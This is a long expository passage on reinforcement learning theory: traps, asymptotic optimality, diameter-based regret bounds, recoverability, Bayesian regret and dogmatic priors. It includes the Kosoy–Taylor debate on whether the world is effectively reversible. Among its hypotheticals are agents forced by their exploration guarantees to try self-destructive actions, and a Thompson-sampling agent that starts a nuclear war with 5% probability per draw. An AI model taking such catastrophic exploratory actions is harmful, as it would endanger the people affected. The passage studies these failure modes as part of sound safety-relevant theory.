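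Randomisation avoids this problem. Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter meet the weak standard with a policy that starts a burst of random exploration with probability 1/t at each step t. The length of the bursts grows as log t. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard in all computable probabilistic environments, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring can fall to 0, which lets its expected future reward approach the optimum, but it still explores infinitely often.

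### Learning without surviving

These standards are useful because they measure learning separately from luck. Suppose the site has to guess which headline to show first, and the effect of a wrong guess is milder, lowering the click rates of two later headlines from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2. After a wrong guess, a site that learns which later headline is better loses about 0.3 clicks per visitor compared with the best policy from the start, and a site that tosses a coin for every visitor loses 0.35. No site could have sublinear regret after that guess. When performance is scored from the current state, the learning site's shortfall per visitor goes to 0, while the coin-tossing site's stays at 0.05.

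But an agent can also meet these standards by ending its own future reward. Suppose every environment in a class has an off switch that permanently ends all reward. A policy that presses it at step 1 is strongly asymptotically optimal throughout the class. It also has external regret of at most 1, at most one suboptimal step, and episodic regret of at most H. A proof that another algorithm meets these standards is therefore evidence that it learns, but not that it will avoid a permanent loss of reward.

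### Why guaranteed exploration leads into traps

Asymptotic optimality can also require an agent to enter a trap. In the earlier example, a site chooses between the safe headline S, worth 1/2 per visitor, and the untested headline U. In U-good, a site that has not yet tested U could always double its future reward by doing so. To be asymptotically optimal there, it must eventually test U with probability 1. U-good and U-bad look the same until the site tests U, so it also tests U with probability 1 in U-bad and ends up in hell. A site that always shows S avoids hell but is not asymptotically optimal for the pair of environments.

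Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and that its actual environment satisfies a "No Heaven" condition, under which the agent's value does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. A value near 1 would mean near-maximal reward over most of the agent's effective horizon. U-bad satisfies the condition because no policy there is worth more than 1/2.

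Under these assumptions, for every event E, with probability 1 either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. E remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a fixed, computable course of action for a fixed number of steps and bring E about with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

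The proof first shows that such an agent tries every course of action infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring. Suppose it tries one only n times. Consider a second environment that behaves like the true one until attempt n+1, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent never sees anything that rules it out. At each new opportunity, the best policy there would be worth 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's own value below 1. So the gap does not go to 0, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore keep trying even courses of action that might destroy it. If each attempt is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1−ε)^n, which goes to 0.

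One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump repeatedly for as long as it could.

The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because it requires the situation that offers access to E to recur with positive long-run frequency, not just infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails.

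The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and it could take a long time. Suppose an agent starts a burst of exploration at step t with probability 1/t, and each burst has a 1% chance of destroying it. The expected number of bursts in a million steps is only about 14, and the agent has about an 87% chance of surviving them all.

"Inaccessible" also covers some harmless cases. If an engineer permanently fences off the only cliff, falling off it becomes inaccessible, but the agent has hardly lost anything. Cohen and colleagues concede that the label doesn't suit a chess program with no means of destroying itself. But they argue that a real-world agent would have to lose a huge amount of ability before it had no means of self-destruction, since even a pen can be used for self-harm.

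The proof also depends on the breadth of the class of environments, because it requires the agent to do well in one where one more dangerous attempt leads to heaven. If a designer had grounds for excluding all such environments, the proof would not apply, but the agent's guarantee would cover a smaller class.

Cohen and colleagues also ran Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling, on a 10×10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents' priors allowed for traps in every cell, but all three explored until they fell into one. Over 20 runs, an agent that left its exploration to a trap-avoiding mentor collected more reward than any of them. The agents could only approximate the planning the theory requires, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

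The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to that step never coming. Trying action 1 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to action 1 ever giving a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with action 0. The agent therefore stops trying action 1, even in environments where the action starts giving rewards at step 200.

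## Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Most regret guarantees for MDPs compare the agent with the best policy followed from the first step. They keep this demanding comparator but restrict the hypothesis class to exclude environments in which an agent can permanently lose access to good outcomes.

### Communicating MDPs, diameter and bias span

An MDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with certainty. For the robot in a building, this means it can get from any room to any other. A single door that locks permanently behind it breaks the condition. The condition requires only that a way back exists. The robot doesn't have to know it, and many policies may never find it.

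Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long the way back can be. The *diameter* of an MDP is

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s],$$

the expected length of the longest journey when the agent always travels as fast as possible. In a communicating MDP with finitely many states, D is finite.

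A finite diameter D rules out trap actions. Whatever the agent does, it can get back to the state it left, in at most D steps on average, and then follow the best policy. A mistake therefore loses at most D+1 units of reward, or (D+1)(1−γ) after normalising, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. A finite diameter also makes the best long-run average reward, ρ*, the same from every state. Jaksch and colleagues define regret as Tρ* minus the reward collected over T steps. This differs from regret against the best T-step policy by at most order D, so if either is sublinear in T, both are.

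A second measure, the *bias span*, reflects how much reward an agent loses by starting in a bad state rather than how long it takes to travel between states. The *bias* of a state is how much more total reward the best policy collects from there than it would by earning ρ* at every step. The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. It is never larger than the diameter D, because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one and miss at most one unit of reward per step. It can be much smaller. If the robot needs 1,000 steps on average to get into a cellar but can leave in one, the cellar raises the diameter to at least 1,000 and may barely change the bias span.

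Many theorems need only a *weakly communicating* MDP. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) defines this as an MDP whose states split into a communicating set and a set of states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best long-run average reward is still the same from every state, so this weaker assumption also excludes trap actions.

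### How UCRL2 uses optimism

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, applies the idea behind UCB to whole MDPs. It works in phases, and at the start of each phase it estimates the average reward and the next-state probabilities for every action in every state, with a margin of error around each estimate. After N tries of an action in a state, the margins are proportional to 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. Many MDPs fit within these margins, and with high probability the true one is among them.

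UCRL2 then searches these candidates for the one that allows the highest average reward, by shifting as much probability as the margins permit towards the most valuable next states. It follows a nearly optimal policy for this optimistic MDP until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. Then it updates its estimates and starts a new phase.

If the true MDP is among the candidates, the optimistic one has an average reward at least as high as ρ*, apart from a small numerical error. A policy that earns what the optimistic MDP predicts therefore has almost no regret. If it earns less, UCRL2 was too generous about some action along the way, and its visits there have also narrowed the margins for that action. A wrong guess about the next state can distort the predicted value by at most D per unit of misplaced probability, because no state is worth more than D above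 another. Adding the errors over all visits, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−p,

$$R_T\le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/p)}$$

for S states, A actions and every T > 1.

UCRL2 rates an untried action as highly as the margins allow, so it tends to try it. In heaven and hell, this could send the learner to hell. In a communicating MDP, the same mistake causes a detour of at most about D steps. Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting regret bound against the optimal policy.

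### The diameter in numbers

The news site's readers might be loyal and always click, or offended and never click. Only one of the site's two headlines offends loyal readers. Once offended, the readers become loyal again with probability δ at each step, whichever headline the site shows. Leaving the offended state takes 1/δ steps on average, so the diameter is 1/δ. The table below shows how the bound grows when S = A = 2. The third column ignores constants and logarithms, and the last includes them, with p = 0.01.

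| Chance of recovery per step, δ | Diameter | DS√(AT) at T = 1,000,000 | Visitors before the full bound falls below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 28,000 | 20 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 280,000 | 2.4 billion |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 28 million | 33 trillion |

The site cannot lose more than a million clicks from a million visitors, so a bound of 28 million guarantees nothing. When its constant and logarithm are included, the bound guarantees nothing at a million visitors even for δ = 0.1.

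An empty bound doesn't show that learning must fail. At δ = 0.0001, a site that shows the offensive headline once and never again loses about 10,000 clicks on average, or 1% of a million. But if the site has only 10,000 visitors, the same mistake loses about 6,300 clicks. If that site cannot tell beforehand which headline is offensive, its expected regret is at least about 3,200 clicks in one of the two versions, although neither contains a trap.

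Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D on which expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that S and A are at least 10, D is not too small and T is at least DSA. Their hard case joins many copies of a two-state MDP in which one state gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Every action leads out of the zero-reward state with the same small probability, except for one action in one copy, which is slightly more likely to do so. Finding that action takes many slow trials. With S = A = 10, D = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, the lower bound is 15,000. Some dependence on the diameter is therefore unavoidable, although the upper bound overstates it.

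Researchers have since proved sharper bounds in terms of the bias span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) aims for the best possible worst-case regret over weakly communicating MDPs whose span is below a given constant. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) attains optimal rates for both average-reward and discounted regret, and shows that a learner with prior knowledge can do better than a learner without it.

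### States that the agent can never reach

UCRL2 has trouble even with a harmless violation of the communicating assumption. Designers often include states that cannot occur. In the Atari game Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid image, but the player cannot create it from a solid wall. UCRL2 treats such a state as possibly reachable and as having the maximum reward, so it keeps exploring to find a way there, and its regret can grow linearly.

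*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) fixes this with an algorithm called TUCRL. Once TUCRL has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/SA) times by step t without reaching any new state, it treats that action as unable to reach one. With ten states and ten actions, the threshold is 100 tries after a million steps. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL periodically reconsiders actions it has ruled out. Its regret is of order D√(ΓSAT) up to logarithmic factors, plus the loss from an initial exploration phase. In this bound, D and S refer only to the part of the MDP that the agent can reach, and Γ is the largest number of possible next states there.

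Fruit and colleagues compared UCRL and TUCRL on a simulated taxi problem in which 100 of the 500 states were unreachable. UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. When they removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly.

Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as handling any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but they also assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Heaven and hell violate this assumption because the agent cannot return from hell. TUCRL can handle states that the agent is never able to reach, but it does not handle traps.

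Even this milder problem has a price. Fruit and colleagues consider an agent in state x that can earn 1/2 per step by staying there. Another action gives up that reward for a probability ε of reaching state y, where the agent can earn 1 per step. If ε is 0, every attempt is wasted. They prove that no algorithm can do both of the following, even if it knows the horizon:

- bring regret below T/6 for every positive ε, after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε
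- keep regret polynomial in log T when ε is 0

The two goals conflict because the agent cannot distinguish a small ε from 0 until an attempt succeeds. To learn quickly when ε is small, the agent must make a number of attempts that grows like a power of T. When ε is 0, the reward lost to these attempts grows at the same rate. TUCRL meets the first goal and has regret of order √T when y is unreachable. An algorithm that met the second could suffer linear regret for a time exponential in a power of the diameter. Prior knowledge of the bias span helps because the agent can use it to decide when to stop trying.

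### Recovery without states

In an environment that responds to the whole history, the agent may never be in the same situation twice, so "getting back" needs another definition. Leike and colleagues compare future values instead. An environment μ is *recoverable* if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^*}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0,$$

where π* is the best policy for μ. An agent may behave as badly as it likes for t−1 steps and then switch to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, its expected prospects at that point are nearly as good as if it had followed the best policy all along, and the difference vanishes as t grows.

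Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, which draws an environment from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that, in every environment in a countable class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current history goes to 0. This is a form of asymptotic optimality, so on its own it does not count past errors against the agent.

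Sublinear regret follows if two further conditions hold. The first, recoverability, requires the best value from the agent's current history to be close to the best value from a history without mistakes. The second requires the discount weights to be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon to grow more slowly than t. Each value then covers a future that is short compared with the run so far, so small gaps in value imply a small gap in average reward. The theorem gives no rate, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

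Being able to undo a mistake is not enough for recoverability if the agent's horizon is too short. With δ = 0.0001 and a fixed effective horizon of 100 steps, the best value a site can achieve is only about 0.01 if its readers are offended, compared with 1 if they are loyal. This gap doesn't shrink as t grows, so the environment is not recoverable under that discounting. It becomes recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit.

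*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that, without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. For example, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and 0.45 at every later step has a discounted total of 5.05, while a steady reward of 0.5 has a total of 5. The agent therefore takes the first option and loses about 0.05 per step for the rest of the run.

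### Resets between episodes

Another way to make mistakes reversible is to restart the environment, as a video game does when the character dies. If every episode lasts H steps and starts in the same state, no mistake can lose more than H units of reward. Fruit and colleagues note that all problems with resets satisfy their assumption about returning to the start, and give Atari games, mountain car and the taxi problem as examples.

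With a reset, the agent doesn't need a way back from its mistakes, but somebody outside the environment has to provide the reset. A simulator can return a robot that drives off a cliff to the top, but after a real fall an engineer has to supply another robot and load it with what the first one learned. The guarantee covers only damage that the reset repairs, so it doesn't cover the harm a news site does by offending its readers if the next episode starts with the same offended readers.

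### The password game

Reversible environments can still take an impractically long time to learn. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a game in which an agent enters a password of n binary digits, one per step. If all the digits are right, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays. If any digit is wrong, it returns to the start after entering the last digit and can try again. All other states give 0.

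The game is communicating, and its diameter is less than 2n. With 20 digits, an agent can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps. But there are about a million possible passwords, and a failed attempt rules out only one, so an agent that tries them in turn needs about 10.5 million steps on average. With 40 digits, the diameter is still below 80, but the average rises to about 22 trillion steps, while the best policy enters the correct password in 40.

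UCRL2's bound allows for this because it includes the number of states. The state records the digits entered so far, so there are about 2^n states. Kosoy argues that the number of states is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since the rules take only a few lines to describe and the password adds n bits. The password game shows that no algorithm can satisfy a regret bound that grows polynomially with the length of this description and the diameter, and sublinearly with T. As with traps, Kosoy attributes the problem to how theorists define such guarantees, not to a weakness in the agent.

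### Quasi-traps

In the password game, the agent learns slowly, although each mistake does little harm. In the example of the offended readers, the agent learns from a single mistake but takes a very long time to recover. Kosoy calls this second kind of mistake a *quasi-trap*, meaning that it is reversible but behaves like a trap on short timescales.

She objects to bounds based on the diameter or the bias span because the worst possible mistake determines the whole guarantee. If an engineer adds a pit to the robot's building that takes the robot 10,000 steps to climb out of, UCRL2's bound rises accordingly, even if a large sign marks the pit and any sensible robot would avoid it.

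The distinction between traps and quasi-traps is exact only in the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. At a fixed γ, Kosoy treats a trap as an action that loses a substantial fraction of the value, so whether an action is a trap becomes a matter of degree. A theorem that allows 10,000 years for recovery is of little use to a person with 50 years to live.

### Is the world effectively reversible?

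Kosoy calls the communicating assumption obviously false in the real world, where someone who jumps off a cliff often cannot undo it. Dropping the assumption also makes good policies harder to compute. Efficient algorithms can approach the highest expected reward under some priors over small communicating MDPs. Without the assumption, Kosoy notes, even approximating the best policy for a prior is NP-hard, including when the prior covers only a small number of deterministic environments. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

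The assumption might still hold approximately, at a large enough scale. In a debate about this with Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, Kosoy pointed to evolution, which resembles a reinforcement learner that tries out genes. In billions of years, it has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth. She found this hard to explain unless causing that much destruction is difficult.

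Taylor replied that most species have gone extinct. She would also not accept an outcome in which 99% of humans died, even if the survivors could rebuild. Whether a loss counts as recoverable depends on whose losses the reward includes, since a death is a trap for the person who dies but usually not for humanity. Evolution's record is also a biased sample, because anyone who examines it must live on a planet where life survived. It would contain no total extinction even if such extinctions were common elsewhere.

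Physics gives a better reason for optimism. Taylor herself listed features of the world that help agents avoid traps. Physical laws are the same everywhere and act locally. The predictable effects of most actions stay nearby and eventually dissipate, for example into heat. Small systems often resemble large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation.

Kosoy inferred from locality and dissipation that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". She used that term to mean, roughly, how far an agent's behaviour departs from some baseline. The second law of thermodynamics rules out strict reversal, but people can use the sun's steady supply of usable energy to repair or replace much of what they break. The heat death of the universe would not count as a trap if no action could prevent it.

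The assumption that mistakes can be undone is least secure for agents with the most optimisation power. The effects of a hunter-gatherer's mistakes fade, but those of a state with nuclear weapons may not. Taylor argued that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought and cannot be learned by trial and error.

### Exploring one layer at a time

Kosoy proposed a weaker condition that allows for traps as long as the knowledge needed to avoid them comes first. The condition assumes a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂, ..., each more powerful than the last. Evolution, humanity and a small group of people could be the first three. The first learner falls into traps at a small rate ε₀ per step and runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much less than 1. The next learner starts with everything the first one observed, and this knowledge keeps its own rate low. The same holds for each later learner, so each layer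 of reality is safe to explore once the previous one is understood.

If ε₀ is one in a million and T₀ is 10,000 steps, the first layer has a risk of about 1%. Ten layers with that risk have a combined risk of almost 10%, so a long sequence is safe only if the risk per layer keeps falling.

The history of physics partly fits this pattern. Kosoy observed that early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions did not know enough to rule out destroying the world. Serious concern came later, when physicists knew enough to name a specific danger. Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and others worried about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) fits less well. Kosoy conceded that, as far as she knew, governments acted only once some damage was apparent, and that CFCs gave no small group an easy way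 to destroy humanity. The case is therefore weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

Taylor found the proposed condition interesting but doubted that our world satisfies it, because to explore the current layer fully, humanity would have to start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy answered that her condition implies the opposite, because people already know enough from earlier layers to avoid that experiment.

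Taylor then considered an agent that gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial, perhaps because a war would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. If the agent uses Thompson sampling, it starts a war with probability 5% each time it draws an environment. After 14 draws without new evidence, the probability that it has started one is just over 50%. Kosoy suggested that the agent could discard the less likely hypothesis instead of acting on it, but she did not prove that this would work.

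She also doubted whether her condition is informative enough. Any learnable class satisfies a version of it, because the first learner can be the algorithm that learns the class. The condition is informative only if that learner is limited, for example in computing power.

It also doesn't settle the problem of heaven and hell, which Kosoy herself raised as a panel with two buttons and one minute to choose. No earlier layer has revealed which button leads to heaven and which to hell, and she asked what assumption could justify ruling out either arrangement. Taylor would keep both possibilities and give up the regret guarantee.

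## Averaging over a prior

An agent that refuses to rule out either arrangement of heaven and hell can still weigh them by how probable they are. Suppose a prior ζ gives a weight ζ(μ) to each environment μ in a countable class, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The *Bayesian regret* of a policy is the average of its regrets under these weights:

$$BR_\gamma(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_\mu \zeta(\mu)\,\bar R_\gamma(\pi,\mu).$$

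A *Bayes-optimal* policy is one with the lowest Bayesian regret. It also has the highest expected reward under the prior, because the best policy's expected reward in each environment doesn't depend on what the agent does.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* combines the environments in a prior into a single environment, the *Bayes mixture*. The mixture predicts each observation by averaging the predictions of all the environments, weighting each environment by its probability given the history so far. A Bayes-optimal policy is an optimal policy for the mixture. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* shows that a deterministic Bayes-optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations.

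### Heaven and hell under a prior

Let A-good have prior probability p and B-good 1−p, and suppose the site opens with headline A with probability q. Its normalised regret is 1−q in A-good and q in B-good, so its Bayesian regret is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+(1-2p)\,q.$$

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. Always opening with A gives 1−p, and always opening with B gives p. The lowest possible Bayesian regret is therefore min(p, 1−p), whatever the horizon or discount factor. With a prior of 0.4 on A-good, the site should open with B, and its normalised Bayesian regret stays at 0.4.

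Evidence lowers the site's Bayesian regret only if it is strong enough to change the decision. Suppose the site gets one clue before it opens, and the clue is right 90% of the time. With a prior of 0.4 on A-good, the site should follow the clue, which brings its Bayesian regret down to 0.1. With a prior of 0.05, a clue for A still leaves B-good about twice as probable as A-good, so the site should open with B regardless, and its Bayesian regret stays at 0.05.

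A prior also determines whether a site should test the untested headline U when the safe headline S earns s per visitor. If U-good has probability p, testing U at once earns p per visitor on average. A Bayes-optimal site therefore tests U at once if p is greater than s, and never if p is smaller. Waiting doesn't help, because showing S gives no information about U. At s = 0.99, the site tests U only if the probability that U is good is above 99%.

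### Averaging does not make a class learnable

If a class is countable and the prior gives every member positive weight, the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to 0 as γ → 1 if and only if its regret goes to 0 in every member of the class.

Suppose the Bayesian regret goes to 0. It is a sum of terms that are never negative, so each term ζ(μ)R̄_γ(π,μ) is at most the whole sum. Dividing by ζ(μ) gives

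$$\bar R_\gamma(\pi,\mu)\le \frac{BR_\gamma(\pi,\zeta)}{\zeta(\mu)},$$

and the right-hand side goes to 0 because ζ(μ) is a fixed positive number.

Now suppose the regret goes to 0 in every environment in the class, and let ε > 0. Some finite set of environments has total prior weight of at least 1−ε/2. Regret never exceeds 1, so the remaining environments together contribute at most ε/2 to the average. Since the set is finite, the regret eventually stays below ε/2 in every environment in it. From then on, the Bayesian regret is below ε.

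It follows that Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable countable class. If any family of policies has vanishing regret throughout the class, its Bayesian regret also vanishes, and the Bayes-optimal family does at least as well. It also follows that no such prior makes an unlearnable class learnable. A designer who gives B-good a probability of 0.001 can bring the Bayesian regret down to 0.001, but running the agent longer won't reduce it further.

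The theorem can fail if the class is uncountable. Suppose headline A always gets a click, B never does, and the site detects whether each visitor uses a phone. The class has one environment for every infinite sequence of phone users and non-users, and under the prior each visitor independently uses a phone with probability 1/2. Consider a policy that shows B up to and including the first visitor without a phone, then shows A forever. It shows B twice on average, so its Bayesian regret goes to 0. But if every visitor uses a phone, it shows B forever and has a regret of 1. That environment doesn't affect the average because its prior probability is 0.

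### Optimal on average, wrong in the actual world

Bayes-optimality can still serve as a standard when regret guarantees fail, since every prior has a Bayes-optimal policy. But it guarantees very little about how well the agent does in its actual environment. An agent that gives A-good a probability of 0.999 starts with A, and if it is in B-good, it loses everything despite having made no error of reasoning.

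AIXI has the same weakness. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau proved that AIXI can be suboptimal. Leike and Hutter attribute this to AIXI learning to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of the actions it avoids. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed. In sequence prediction, changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

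Pareto optimality does not help either. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, so is every other policy. This is because if two deterministic policies first choose differently at some history, some computable environment leads up to that history and then sends the first policy to heaven and the second to hell. Another environment does the opposite, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

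### Priors that freeze the agent

A prior can also keep an agent from ever finding out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy π, any mixture ξ that covers all computable environments, and a small ε > 0. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

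$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 1/(1+ε) on ν and ε/(1+ε) on ξ. Since ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, its observations can't change these weights. If the agent deviates, it earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε). It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

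For example, let π be "always show A" and ε = 0.01. The prior then gives a probability of about 99% that any other headline will ruin the site. If 2% of visitors click on A, the expected number of clicks per visitor is about 0.02 for A and at most 0.0099 for any other headline. The site therefore keeps showing A. If 90% of visitors would click on B, this loses 0.88 clicks per visitor. After a million visitors, the estimated probability that changing the headline would ruin the site is still 99%.

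Leike and Hutter conclude that, for every computable policy, some prior makes AIXI earn, in every environment, within ε of what that policy earns. We can therefore predict almost nothing about an agent's behavior from knowing only that it is Bayes-optimal for some prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter call their prior "dogmatic", but it still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* would call it "non-dogmatic".

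If the agent cares only about its first m steps, some priors even make every policy optimal. In one such prior, each program contains a hidden string of m bits that determines, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions. All strings are equally probable, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Leike and Hutter concede that this prior is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits.

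Priors milder than the dogmatic prior can have the same effect, so the problem doesn't depend on a contrived prior. Kosoy calls it "Bayesian paranoia". Her example is an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. This hypothesis is fairly simple, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it some weight. The agent never lifts its arm, so it never learns otherwise. Even a slight suspicion is enough if lifting the arm would gain little. If the agent earns 0.5 per step with its arm down and would earn 0.51 with it raised, a 2% chance of hell is enough to keep the arm down, because 0.98 × 0.51 is just under 0.5.

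If a class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal family learns it as the horizon grows, under any prior that gives every member positive weight. The prospect of a loss can therefore prevent learning in the long run only if the loss is permanent, or at least lasts for as long as the agent cares about.

A commenter in the discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* suggested a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try the actions it avoids. This works if those actions are safe, but if lifting the arm really does lead to hell, the override sends the agent there. The operator therefore needs to know which actions are safe, and can't get that knowledge from the agent's prior.

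### Computing a Bayes-optimal policy

A designer who trusts her prior still has to compute the policy, which becomes NP-hard once traps are possible. In her debate with Taylor, Kosoy suspected, but had no proof, that approximating Bayes-optimality was infeasible in general. In her later notes, she states the hardness as a fact.

A reduction from satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem, proves this. An instance of satisfiability is a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In the reduction, the agent passes through n states, one for each variable, and chooses "true" or "false" in each. The prior is uniform over m environments, one for each clause. In a clause's environment, the agent goes to heaven as soon as one of its choices satisfies that clause, and to hell if it gets through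 all n variables without satisfying it.

Until the agent reaches heaven, it sees the same thing in every environment, so its plan amounts to a single assignment. The plan's long-run expected reward is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. This reward can equal 1 only if some assignment satisfies every clause. An efficient way to find Bayes-optimal policies would therefore solve satisfiability. With one variable x and the two clauses "x is true" and "x is false", the construction reproduces A-good and B-good.

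Each environment here is easy to solve on its own, and the whole prior is short enough to write down, with n+2 states, two actions and m environments. Planning over the prior is harder because the planner may have to consider every set of environments that the agent might not yet have ruled out, and there are at most 2^m of these sets. A planner can go through all 32 sets when m is 5, but there are up to about 10^30 when m is 100.

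Approximation doesn't avoid the problem. If each clause involves three different variables, tossing a coin for each variable satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

The same construction supports another of Kosoy's claims, that it is NP-hard to tell whether a given prior is learnable. If some assignment satisfies every clause, following it gives vanishing regret in every environment. If no assignment does, every policy has Bayesian regret of at least 1/m in the limit.

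The hardness disappears if the agent can try again, because it no longer needs a single assignment that satisfies every clause. Suppose it returns to the first variable instead of going to hell. It can then work down the list of clauses, satisfying one on each pass, and it will reach heaven after at most m passes.

Kosoy wants an efficient algorithm that guarantees some minimum reward relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and a proof that no efficient algorithm can do much better. Without traps, the algorithm should approach Bayes-optimal reward, and small traps should reduce its reward only in proportion to their size. She had only speculated about how to build one. Some priors with traps are easier to handle, because the agent can study the danger safely before it has to act.

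### What counts as a trap depends on the hypotheses

Bayesian regret also depends on a choice that makes no difference to what the agent sees or does. Take A-good and B-good with probability 1/2 each. Now replace them with a single environment in which a hidden fair coin lands before the first visitor and decides which headline is good. The probability of every observation, given the site's actions, is the same as before. The regrets are different:

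| | Two environments, probability 1/2 each | One environment with a coin inside |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of the best policy for each environment | T | T/2 |
| Site's expected reward | T/2 | T/2 |
| Bayesian regret | T/2 | 0 |
| Trap action at the start | One in each environment | None |

Someone who knows that the world is A-good knows which headline to show, but someone who knows only that the world contains a fair coin does not. In the second case, the site does as well as the best policy whichever headline it picks. Kosoy told Taylor that whether there is a trap depends on which uncertainty is part of the agent's state of knowledge and which is part of the world itself. The agent can't settle this by experiment, because both descriptions predict the same observations.

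Kosoy proposes to make use of this freedom. Let h be a hypothesis drawn from the prior ζ, ρ(h) the environment it describes, and V(μ,γ) the normalised reward of the best policy for μ. The mixture is ζ* = E[ρ(h)], and the Bayesian regret of its Bayes-optimal policy is

$$Rg(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\big[V(\rho(h),\gamma)\big]-V(\zeta^*,\gamma).$$

The first term depends on how the prior divides the mixture into hypotheses, while the second depends only on the mixture itself. Rg may therefore go to 0 under one division of a mixture but not under another.

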